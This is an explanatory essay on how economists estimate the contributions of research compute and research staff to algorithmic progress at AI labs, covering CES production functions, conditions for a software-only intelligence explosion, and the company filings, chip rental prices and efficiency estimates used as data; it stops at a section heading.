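# Estimating how compute and research staff contribute to AI progress when technology is changing

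## The quantities to be estimated and why forecasts need them

At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), people propose better ways to build and train models, and computers run the experiments that test these proposals. Economists treat this research as a form of production, with research staff and research compute as inputs and better algorithms as the output. Research compute is the computation used for experiments and other research, excluding the final training run of a released model and serving customers. Economists have long studied how much each input contributes to production in factories and farms, and how far one input can replace another. These quantities are harder to estimate for AI research because the technology changes quickly while the data come in and because only a few companies work at the largest scale.

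If a lab doubles its research staff but buys no extra compute, its algorithms may improve hardly any faster if the new researchers mostly wait for processors, or a good deal faster if they design sharper experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. Forecasters need to know how much faster because AI systems that can do a researcher's job would multiply the effective staff by far more than two, while the stock of chips would grow much more slowly. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, consider the extreme case of a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researcher. Experts disagree wildly about what would follow, and Ho and Whitfill attribute this mainly to weak evidence.

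### The idea production function

The inputs are research compute, K, and research staff, L, which in practice is usually measured by headcount. The output is algorithmic efficiency, A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. One of the paper's measures is the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure.

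Most forecasts link the inputs to A through an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for economic growth in general:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which A improves. F(K, L) is research effort, a single index that combines compute and staff, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ, normally at most 1, allows for crowding, which occurs when teams working at the same time duplicate one another's results. With λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of improvement, but with λ = 0.5 it adds only 41%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the usual names for two effects, "stepping on toes" for crowding and "fishing out" for later ideas being harder to find.

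The exponent φ captures fishing out. If research effort is constant and φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises, so a lab has to keep adding effort to sustain the same rate of progress. If φ equals 1, constant effort sustains constant growth, and if φ is above 1, progress accelerates without extra effort. Many papers write 1 − β in place of φ, so that a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

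### How compute and staff combine

The equation leaves open how K and L make up research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which is also the usual choice elsewhere in economics:

F(K, L) = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form K^γ · L^(1−γ).

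The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a lab changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative price changes. Let w be the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. If w/p rises by 10% and technology stays the same, a lab that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by about 5% when σ = 0.5, by 10% when σ = 1 and by about 21% when σ = 2. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute's share of research spending falls if the inputs are complements and rises if they are substitutes.

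A small calculation shows what σ does to research output. Give the inputs equal weight (γ = 0.5), choose units so that K, L and F all equal 1 today, and hold compute at 1 while staff grows. Research effort then becomes:

| Staff multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| any number, however large | below 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

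The elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ, barely matters when staff doubles, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation when staff grows a hundredfold. This is a problem for forecasters, who care about enormous changes, because the changes economists can observe are mostly modest. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that existing estimates for other industries often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and calls the extrapolation from there to AI research "truly heroic".

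The ceiling depends strongly on σ. With equal weights, it is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 0.83. Davidson doubts values of σ below about 0.77 because he thinks it implausible that unlimited, superhumanly able researchers could speed up algorithmic progress less than tenfold on today's compute. That premise is a judgement he formed partly by talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, and someone who believes in a low ceiling can reject it.

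### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how the trade-off between the inputs shifts as their proportions change. The elasticity of research effort to an input describes what that input contributes at the current mix. It is the percentage rise in F from 1% more of the input, with the other held constant. In the calculation above, the elasticity to staff starts at 0.5 for every value of σ, which is why the top row of the table varies so little. After a tenfold increase in staff, it falls to 0.09 if σ = 0.5, stays at 0.5 if σ = 1 and rises to 0.76 if σ = 2. The effect of doubling a lab's staff depends mostly on the elasticity at the current mix and on λ, so even an exact estimate of that effect would barely narrow the range of plausible values for σ.

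A lab's accounts offer a simple way to estimate the elasticities to each input. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs and F has constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles F), each input's elasticity equals its share of research spending. This is because a lab that got more from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries would move money into chips until the two returns were equal. Labs may misjudge these returns, in which case the shares reflect what they believe about the inputs. Even perfect accounts for a single year would not be enough to estimate σ, which requires observing how the mix of inputs responds when relative prices change.

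The third quantity is the return to research, λ/(1−φ). It takes research effort as given and measures the long-run percentage rise in A from 1% more of it. Ho and Whitfill explain that the return is 1 if doubling the research input eventually doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples it. The formula divides the immediate gain in speed (λ) by the drag from ideas getting harder to find (1−φ). When A grows at a steady rate, the return also equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is how most studies estimate it.

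Forecasts need estimates of both the return to research, which describes how progress depends on F, and the way staff and compute produce F. Without the second estimate, a lab that knew its return to research exactly still couldn't predict the effect of extra staff.

### What the data have to do

To estimate σ, economists would like panel data, which are observations of the same firms over several years. Whitfill and Wu assembled a small panel with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A panel allows for fixed effects, which are separate intercepts for each firm or each year. Suppose one lab has always used more compute per researcher than its rivals because of the problems it works on. A firm fixed effect removes that permanent difference, so the estimate depends on changes within each lab. A year fixed effect removes changes that affect every lab at once, such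 as a general fall in chip prices. This leaves only the differences between labs in the same year, which may provide little information when there are only four labs.

The problem behind these choices is identification. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the assumptions, would determine a single value for it. Suppose, for example, that A and research effort both grow at the same steady rate. The pair λ = 1, φ = 0 fits that history perfectly, and so does the pair λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5, since both give a return to research of 1. Another century of the same steady growth would not distinguish them. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that data of this sort pin down the individual exponents poorly, and hope that the ratio can be estimated better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states his conditions for runaway progress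 only in terms of ratios that observable growth rates can identify.

### Three places where technology changes

Technological change enters the picture at three points, and an estimate that mixes them up will be wrong.

The progress that the labs are trying to make is the output, A, of the idea production function. It is the only kind of progress that the function describes directly.

Technological change also affects how useful each input is. A coding assistant can let one researcher do the work of two, and a better way of running small experiments can let the same number of chips test twice as many ideas. Economists therefore write research effort as F(B_K·K, B_L·L), where B_K and B_L are the amounts of useful input that a unit of compute and a researcher supply. The change is called neutral if B_K and B_L rise by the same percentage, because the best mix of compute and staff at given prices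 then stays the same. It is called biased if one rises faster, which generally shifts the best mix even when prices are constant.

Finally, technological change affects the price of compute. Better chips cut p, and since wages at the labs have not fallen with it, w/p has risen steeply. This can happen without any change in F. The lab moves along the same production function to a new mix of compute and staff, and this kind of movement can be used to estimate σ.

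Over the past decade, A rose, compute became much cheaper, and researchers' tools improved. An economist who finds that labs now use far more compute per researcher therefore cannot immediately tell whether the cause is cheaper compute or a change in how labs do research. A change in A can also be a change in B_K, if the new algorithms let labs run experiments with less compute, and this possibility greatly affects the forecasts.

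### When progress explodes on fixed compute

The forecast that has drawn most attention to σ concerns a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms they run on, with no growth in hardware, and progress keeps speeding up. Whitfill and Wu work out when this can happen. They suppose that at some date an AI arrives that perfectly substitutes for a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. A lab that has K_inf units for running its models can then run A·K_inf/c copies, and its research staff becomes

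L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is the number of humans. Everything except A stays fixed. Better algorithms now mean more researchers, who find better algorithms. Whether the loop takes off depends on what the extra researchers add to research effort when the compute for experiments does not grow:

| Substitution | Research effort as A grows | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | approaches a ceiling set by K | φ > 1 |
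| σ = 1 | grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 |

Substituting the middle column into the idea production function gives the conditions. If σ is above 1, research effort grows in proportion to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + λ), and the growth rate keeps rising when φ + λ exceeds 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the extra researchers contribute less, by the factor 1−γ. With complements, they eventually contribute nothing, so the growth rate keeps rising only if φ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ fairly implausible, since it would mean that a constant team of humans could set off an explosion without help from AI.

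If φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sum is 1.3 when σ is above 1, and progress explodes. At σ = 1 the sum is 0.9 and progress slows down, and with σ below 1 it slows down more. The return to research is 1.6 in every case. When φ is below 1 and the inputs are substitutes, progress explodes exactly when the return to research is above 1, the threshold most of the debate uses. The threshold is higher in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1). Ho and Whitfill put compute's elasticity at about two thirds, so the return has to exceed 3. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they model experiments.

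"Explosive" growth can mean growth that is faster than exponential or growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The two coincide in equations where dA/dt is a power of A, but Ord shows that they can differ for other functions. If dA/dt equals A·log(A), A outgrows every exponential yet stays finite at every date. Nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and Ord treats a predicted date for infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting some time before it. He also notes that growth in A alone means more AI labour from the same chips, not smarter AI.

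Forecasts also depend on the assumption that compute is fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research, and find that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Growth could therefore explode even if software improvements alone, with compute fixed, would not be enough.

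### Cheaper experiments

Davidson has a good reply to the pessimistic row of the table. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms multiply the effective number of researchers but leave research compute at K. Davidson argues that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so B_K in the notation above rises with A.

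If A multiplies both inputs, research effort is F(A·K, A·K_inf/c), ignoring the human staff, who soon make up a negligible share of the total. With constant returns to scale, this equals A times F(K, K_inf/c), which is constant. Research effort then grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, and the condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1 in every row. Growth in the example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8 is now explosive even at σ = 0.5. Complementarity holds progress back only if one input lags behind the other, and here both grow at the same rate.

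How much of this holds depends on whether algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers. AI experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers are trained models being run, and training and inference efficiency need not improve at the same rate. With σ below 1, the slower of the two would limit the rate of progress.

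A sceptic can also argue that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Better algorithms would not let a lab run more of these, because the lab puts its savings into a larger frontier model and the experiments have to grow with it. Davidson replies, first, that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This second point is evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, since labs hired heavily over the same years and the new staff could have made up part of the shortfall. It also concerns the world as a whole, and a lab whose budget grew along with its largest runs could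 have kept its own number of near-frontier experiments steady.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about complements by another route. In his model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do a growing share of them. Runaway progress is possible with σ below 1 if the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough and AI labour becomes cheap fast enough. His σ governs substitution between tasks, and between human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers, so it differs somewhat from the one Whitfill and Wu estimate. He leaves compute for experiments out of the model. Lacking direct evidence, he takes a baseline σ of 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In his simulations, learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the rate of efficiency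 progress would remove 45%. But the 2% does not measure the value of a good estimate of substitution between research compute and staff, because his range stops short of 1, where the ceiling disappears, and a shortage of experiments cannot arise in his model.

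## Building the data: compute, staff, prices and algorithmic progress

To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ, an economist needs data on each lab's research compute, research staff, wages and price of compute in each year. Estimating the return to research also requires a series for algorithmic efficiency, A. Labs do not publish most of these numbers, so researchers piece them together from share-offering documents, press reports, chip counts and benchmark scores.

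### Staff and wages

The ideal measure of research staff would be the hours spent improving algorithms, weighted by how productive the researchers are. Outsiders usually have only total headcount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a public dataset covering the main AI companies' staff, revenue, funding, usage and compute spending. But total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and customer support. If a lab grows from 300 researchers among 500 employees to 600 among 1,500, its headcount triples while its research staff only doubles. An analyst who uses headcount will then understate the growth in compute per researcher. The totals are also uncertain, since market research firms' figures for OpenAI have been about twice as high as those in press reports since the end of 2023.

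A headcount also treats a new graduate and a famous research lead as the same amount of labour. The usual correction is to weight people by pay. Suppose a lab employs 100 senior researchers at $1.5 million a year and 100 junior ones at $500,000, and then hires 100 more juniors. Headcount rises by 50%, but pay-weighted labour rises by only 25%. The correction assumes that pay reflects productivity, which is doubtful when labs bid against each other for a few well-known people.

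Pay is hard to measure because much of it comes as shares. Accountants generally value a share grant on the day the company makes it and spread that cost over the following years. If the company's value then rises tenfold, the accounts show only a fraction of what an employee would give up by leaving. The relevant wage for a hiring decision is what the lab must offer the next researcher today, which can be much higher than payroll divided by headcount.

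Company totals can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, according to the company's amended prospectus (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An analyst who calculated staff costs as total expenses minus compute would mistake these charges for a jump in wages.

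Epoch AI had to use that subtraction to break down Anthropic's 2025 spending. Working from press reports, it started with total expenses of $9.7 billion and subtracted $4.1 billion for research and development (R&D) compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, which left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The figures are more reliable for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

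Compute therefore made up 75% of combined spending on compute and staff at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. If the companies minimise their costs, these shares estimate how strongly research effort responds to compute at their current mix of the two. Staff costs include employees who do no research, which biases compute's share downwards, but compute costs include final training runs, which biases the share upwards.

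### Separating research from final training runs

Company accounts usually combine research compute and final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the split for three companies. The last column below is calculated from those shares.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
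|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The remainder paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the totals come from their share-offering documents, and Denain and Wu built up the cost of the final runs model by model. They started from the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run, and converted it into dollars:

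cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chip. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 combinations of the uncertain quantities to see how much the answer could vary. Each combination used the same utilisation and price for every model, because a wrong guess about market conditions would affect all the models. They also compared each spending period with models released a quarter later, because companies pay for research months before a release.

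The resulting shares are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, has an estimated cost of $5 million to $51 million, and excluding the Hailuo family cuts MiniMax's share to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not the cost of its own hardware, so its true share is probably lower. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the cost of a given number of operations. Their $141 million for MiniMax covers twelve months, but Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for only nine of those months. An analyst building a panel would have to check the prospectus to explain the discrepancy.

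The shares still support the broad finding that final runs take up a minority of R&D compute, since no plausible correction would push any of them above half. They give much less support to scaling up published training compute by a fixed factor, as Whitfill and Wu do when they assume a constant ratio of research to training compute. The ratio in the last column differs almost threefold between companies. A firm fixed effect would absorb permanent differences between companies but not changes in the ratio over time, which a single estimate per company cannot show.

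### Dollars, chips or operations

An economist can measure compute in dollars, chip-hours or operations performed, and the choice affects what counts as technological change. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as its other research, they would account for 9.6% of its spending on research compute but 17.5% of the operations.

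Suppose a lab writes better scheduling software that keeps its research chips busier. If we measure research compute in chip-hours, B_K rises because the lab has the same number of chip-hours but each is more useful. If we measure it in operations, the software increases the quantity of compute instead. Either unit works if the price is per the same unit, but a panel that uses operations for one firm and chip-hours for another will show technological differences that don't exist.

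An analyst can also estimate a company's compute by counting its chips instead of using its financial accounts. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of comparison. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of around 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Both figures cover all uses, so the analyst still has to estimate how much went to research.

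Records of individual computing jobs would solve most of this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours, chip type and purpose of every workload. The log is meant to verify an agreement to slow AI development, but it would also give economists almost exactly the research compute series they want.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

The most detailed accounts from a frontier AI company are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that the company put its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of this went to R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.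 The split is an estimate because the same chips can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, so the company has to choose a rule for dividing their cost.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, November 2026) provides a longer series. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending had grown fourfold a year from 2023, it would have reached $6.9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI had estimated $6.8 billion from press reports before the filing, so the press-based numbers seem to have been reasonable for Anthropic.

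These figures describe spending on all compute. Converting them into growth of research compute requires the research share in each year and, most importantly, the price of compute. Anthropic spent about 2.2 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in an average quarter of the first half. If the average price of its compute rose by 20%, the quantity grew only 1.8-fold. The price probably did rise, because Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments. Such compute, in the words Nolan quotes, "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals.

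OpenAI's accounts are available only secondhand. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of an audited 2025 statement showing $34 billion in costs, close to half of which was paid to Microsoft. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, so the prices it charges OpenAI may reflect more than the market value of the chips.

### The price of compute

The compute price in w/p should be what a particular lab would pay for one more unit of research compute, because a lab that minimises its costs compares the next chip-hour with the next hire, regardless of what it paid for the chips it already has. In 2026 Anthropic was apparently buying extra chip-hours on short-term contracts, while its average cost still reflected cheaper long-term ones. Dividing its total chip spending by its total chips would therefore have understated the price relevant to its decisions.

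Published rental rates are closer to the price of an extra chip-hour, but they differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures for the H100 in mid-October. An index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The samples and dates differ, so the gap is not a reliable measure of discounts. A lab that rents a hundred thousand chips probably pays less than either rate.

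Rental prices rose in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese trade outlet TMTPost reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates on 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour for the H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for the newer B200. The index of completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to mid-October. By late November, the B200 had reached $9.52 and was still rising, while the more expensive B300 had fallen to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An analyst who extrapolated the long decline in computing costs into 2026 would therefore get the direction of change wrong for some chips.

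But the price of computation also depends on how fast the chip is. A B200 performs a little over twice as many operations per second as an H100. At Nebius's list prices, a lab that kept its H100s paid 17% more per operation in October than in September, while one that switched to B200s paid about 3% less. Economists adjust for such changes with a deflator, a price index that holds quality constant, but they have no accepted one for AI compute, partly because a chip's quality depends on the job. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity in raw operations grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, so an index based on operations would have missed much of the improvement.

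Owned chips have no rental price. Their annual cost, which economists call the user cost, is roughly the purchase price times the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate, plus running costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With interest at 8%, the user cost is $13.4 billion a year if the whole facility wears out over four years and $8.7 billion if it lasts eight. Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will stay worth running, so the user cost is uncertain.

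Whether labs own or rent their compute is about to matter more for measuring its price. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plan to set up its own data centres, and Nolan reports total spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. When a lab moves from renting to owning, depreciation replaces rent in its accounts, so the measured price of compute can jump even if the lab's real costs do not.

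### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Analysts can't observe A directly, so they estimate it much as economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of a country's output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. They measure how much a model's capability has improved, subtract the improvement expected from the extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. If a developer trains a new model with 4 times as much compute as the previous one, and the old methods would have needed 12 times as much to reach the same performance, A has tripled. Any error in measuring capability or compute also affects the estimate of A.

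Anson Ho reviewed the resulting estimates in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, long the standard reference but now mostly of historical interest, found that A grew about threefold a year. Updating the data later gave a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho lists the 2025 central estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker as threefold too, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, but Ho cautions that this guess could easily change.

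The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's tenfold guess also includes post-training, where the first reasoning models brought roughly tenfold efficiency gains on some science and mathematics tests. Public data on post-training compute are so scarce that no one has estimated a reliable trend, and Ho's figure rests partly on judgement.

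Estimates of algorithmic progress depend as much on method as on scope. A 2025 study by Ho and colleagues used three approaches and produced central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year. The simplest approach is to choose a level of capability and track how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. This can produce absurd results because few models sit at any one level. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that is 5^12, or 244 million-fold a year. The calculation treats the fivefold gap as a month of progress, although it was mostly a difference between two companies.

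Statistical models avoid that problem by fitting one relationship between capability, compute and time to many models at once. They usually assume that every lab has equally good algorithms on a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could bias the estimates so badly that progress might be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found. For instance, if the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute.

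Estimates of A also depend on how analysts count training compute. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so A appears to jump. Synthetic data has a similar effect, but the compute used to generate it may already be in the series for research compute, since companies count it as R&D. If a lab moves compute from its final training run into data generation, its measured research input and algorithmic progress both rise, even if the total compute behind the finished model has not changed.

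Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold improvement for matching GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, but this figure covers one small model and one narrow measure of prediction error. Gains may be larger for models trained with more compute. Benchmarks, however, tend to overstate progress when developers tune their models to them.

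Assuming tenfold rather than threefold growth slightly more than doubles the estimated return to research for a given growth of research effort, because the return depends on logarithms and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks several-fold annual progress is likely, because quite different methods support it. That seems fair, though the agreement between methods doesn't help much in choosing between 3 and 10.

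A worse problem for panel estimation is that no public series of A exists for individual firms. Building one would require the training compute and capability of each lab's models year by year, and the leading labs have largely stopped publishing training compute. Only isolated comparisons are possible. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as its GPT-3 of 2020 and scored far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year at OpenAI. But because this is a five-year average, it can't show whether A rose faster in the years when OpenAI hired more people.

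Assigning the industry-wide estimate of A to every lab makes firm-level comparison useless, because a year fixed effect would absorb the whole series. Studies of σ avoid this problem by comparing input mixes with relative prices, which doesn't require A, but anyone estimating the idea production function itself from a panel of labs still faces it.

### AI labour

Headcount measures research labour only as long as people do the research. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through its own model, Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. A researcher in 2026 is therefore a different unit of input from a researcher in 2022. The increase in code does not mean that each engineer does eight times as much research, since code is only one part of research and the same task can be done with longer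 code.

The natural remedy is to treat AI labour as a third input, with its own quantity and elasticities of substitution with compute and human staff. But AI labour runs on compute, so existing data count it as research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular disclosure of how much R&D is done by AI and how companies allocate their compute. Citing that publication, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July.

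Suppose all of this 12% was used to run AI researchers, and the share was zero a few years earlier. If compute for experiments stayed at 88 units, the recorded total would have risen from 88 to 100. The data would show 14% more compute per researcher, even though labour had grown and compute for experiments had not. Correcting for this is harder in practice because AI agents also launch experiments. The compute that runs an agent belongs with labour, while the compute for its experiments belongs with research compute, so a category defined by who directs the work has to be split between the two.

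Even a perfect record of the chips used to run AI systems for research would not measure AI labour, because better algorithms get more work from the same chip and better models do work that earlier ones could not do at all. The relative price, which is the wage divided by the price of compute, describes the trade-off between people and chips. But a lab choosing between running another agent and running another experiment pays the price of compute for both, so its choice depends on how much research an agent produces per chip-hour.

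Separating these inputs can substantially change an estimate, as a recent disagreement shows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR concluded that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more research compute, and that accounting for this growth in compute reduces AI's share to below half.

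One version of his calculation makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the lab also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, whereas doubling labour alone would raise it by 46%. Even if AI deserves credit for the extra compute because it led the lab to buy it, a production function needs the two quantities separately. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

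### What random error does to an estimate

Errors in these series do more than make estimates imprecise. Random error in an explanatory variable pushes its coefficient towards zero, which economists call attenuation. Suppose the true σ is 1.2, so compute and staff are substitutes, and an analyst regresses the logarithm of compute per researcher, K/L, on the logarithm of the relative price, w/p. After removing firm and year averages, the true log relative price is either 0.2 below or 0.2 above zero. The recorded price is off by 0.2 in either direction, at random. Four equally common cases result:

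| True log(w/p) | Recorded log(w/p) | True log(K/L) | log(K/L) from deflated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| +0.2 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.24 | +0.44 |

We start with the third column and treat the chip count as correct. The regression line runs from −0.24 at a recorded price of −0.4 to +0.24 at +0.4, so its slope is 0.6. The analyst wrongly concludes that the inputs are complements, because errors in the recorded price have spread the points horizontally without moving them vertically. In general, the estimated coefficient is the true one multiplied by V/(V + U), where V is the variance of the true variable and U is the variance of the error. Here V and U are equal, so the estimate is half the true value.

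The factor depends on the variances, not the sample size, so collecting more observations of the same quality would not help. Removing the year fixed effects would help, because the steep common rise in w/p would then add to V. If V became nine times as large as U, the estimate would be 1.08. But the estimate would then rely on the common trend, so everything else that changed in AI research over those years would affect it.

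The last column shows the estimate when the analyst calculates the quantity of compute by dividing spending by the recorded price instead of counting chips. If the recorded price of compute is too low, both the relative price and the quantity of compute look too high. The error now moves each point sideways and vertically by the same amount, which pulls the estimated slope towards 1. The estimate becomes 1.1, halfway between the true 1.2 and 1. With a true σ of 0.5, it would be 0.75. Dividing payroll by a faulty headcount to obtain the wage has the same effect. These errors therefore make both complements and substitutes look more like the Cobb-Douglas case.

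Random error in K/L alone is less harmful in this regression, since it widens the margin of error without shifting the estimate. Random error in compute or staff does more harm when they are the explanatory variables and A is the outcome. Labs tend to expand compute and staff together, so if research compute is measured less accurately than staff, the estimated effect of staff will include some of compute's contribution.

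## Separating substitution from biased technological change

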